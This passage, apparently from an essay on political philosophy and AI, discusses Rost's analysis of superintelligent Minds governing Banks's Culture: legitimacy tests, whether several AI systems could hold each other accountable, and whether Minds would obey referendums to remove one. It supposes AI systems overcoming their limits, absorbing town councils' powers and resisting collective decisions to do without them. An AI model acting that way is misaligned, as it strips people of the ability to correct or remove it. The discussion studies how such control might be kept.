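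Rost considers the objection that he chose tests a superintelligence was bound to fail. He replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, such as central banks and courts, which shows that they can distinguish between human institutions. But any ruler whose reasoning is beyond human understanding will, by definition, fail a test that requires people to follow that reasoning. Rost accepts that if the reasoning turned out to be hidden rather than beyond human understanding, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

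### What a second authority would change

Rost assesses a single authority because it is the simplest case, but says several might do better, particularly on resilience and non-domination. Resilience is the clearest gain, because each of the Culture's largest ships has all of the Culture's knowledge and abilities, so the others can carry on if one, or a thousand, are lost.

A second AI system could help hold the first accountable by telling people what the first one's explanation left out. As with personal agents, people who can't evaluate either system would still have to trust one of them. The second system therefore helps most when it can point to something people can check themselves, such as a failed forecast.

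Rival AI systems might also guard the boundaries between their jobs, since one that expands may take work from another. But they would have less reason to guard the boundary between their work and people's. Two AI systems could stay out of each other's jobs while both took over more of what town councils used to do. Giving one of them the job of defending the councils would help, as long as it couldn't gain any of the councils' powers itself.

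Corrigibility and non-domination change the most when there are several AI systems instead of one. Rost finds it paradoxical that an AI system should accept limits it could overcome. If there were several systems, one of them might not be able to overcome its limits, because the others could help people remove it. People would then need help from some of the systems, but they wouldn't need to be stronger than any of them.

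Human constitutions work somewhat like this. An army is stronger than any judge, but generals usually obey court rulings, partly because each expects the other officers and officials to side with the court. Similarly, a Hub might obey a referendum because it expected other Minds to enforce the result. Each of those Minds would have the same reason to obey if its own residents voted against it. If the expectation were firm enough, people could dismiss any one Mind as well as choose which Mind ruled them.

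Expectations like these are fragile because Minds, unlike today's soldiers and governments, have no neighbours in the crowd and don't need people's work. They could also agree on a change of policy much faster than human officers could.

If the residents of an Orbital voted to replace their Hub, other Minds would have good reason to make it step down, because a Hub that ignored a referendum would damage people's trust in all of them. If everyone in the Culture voted to live without Minds, however, every Mind would have a stake in the result, and people would have to rely on the Minds to carry it out.
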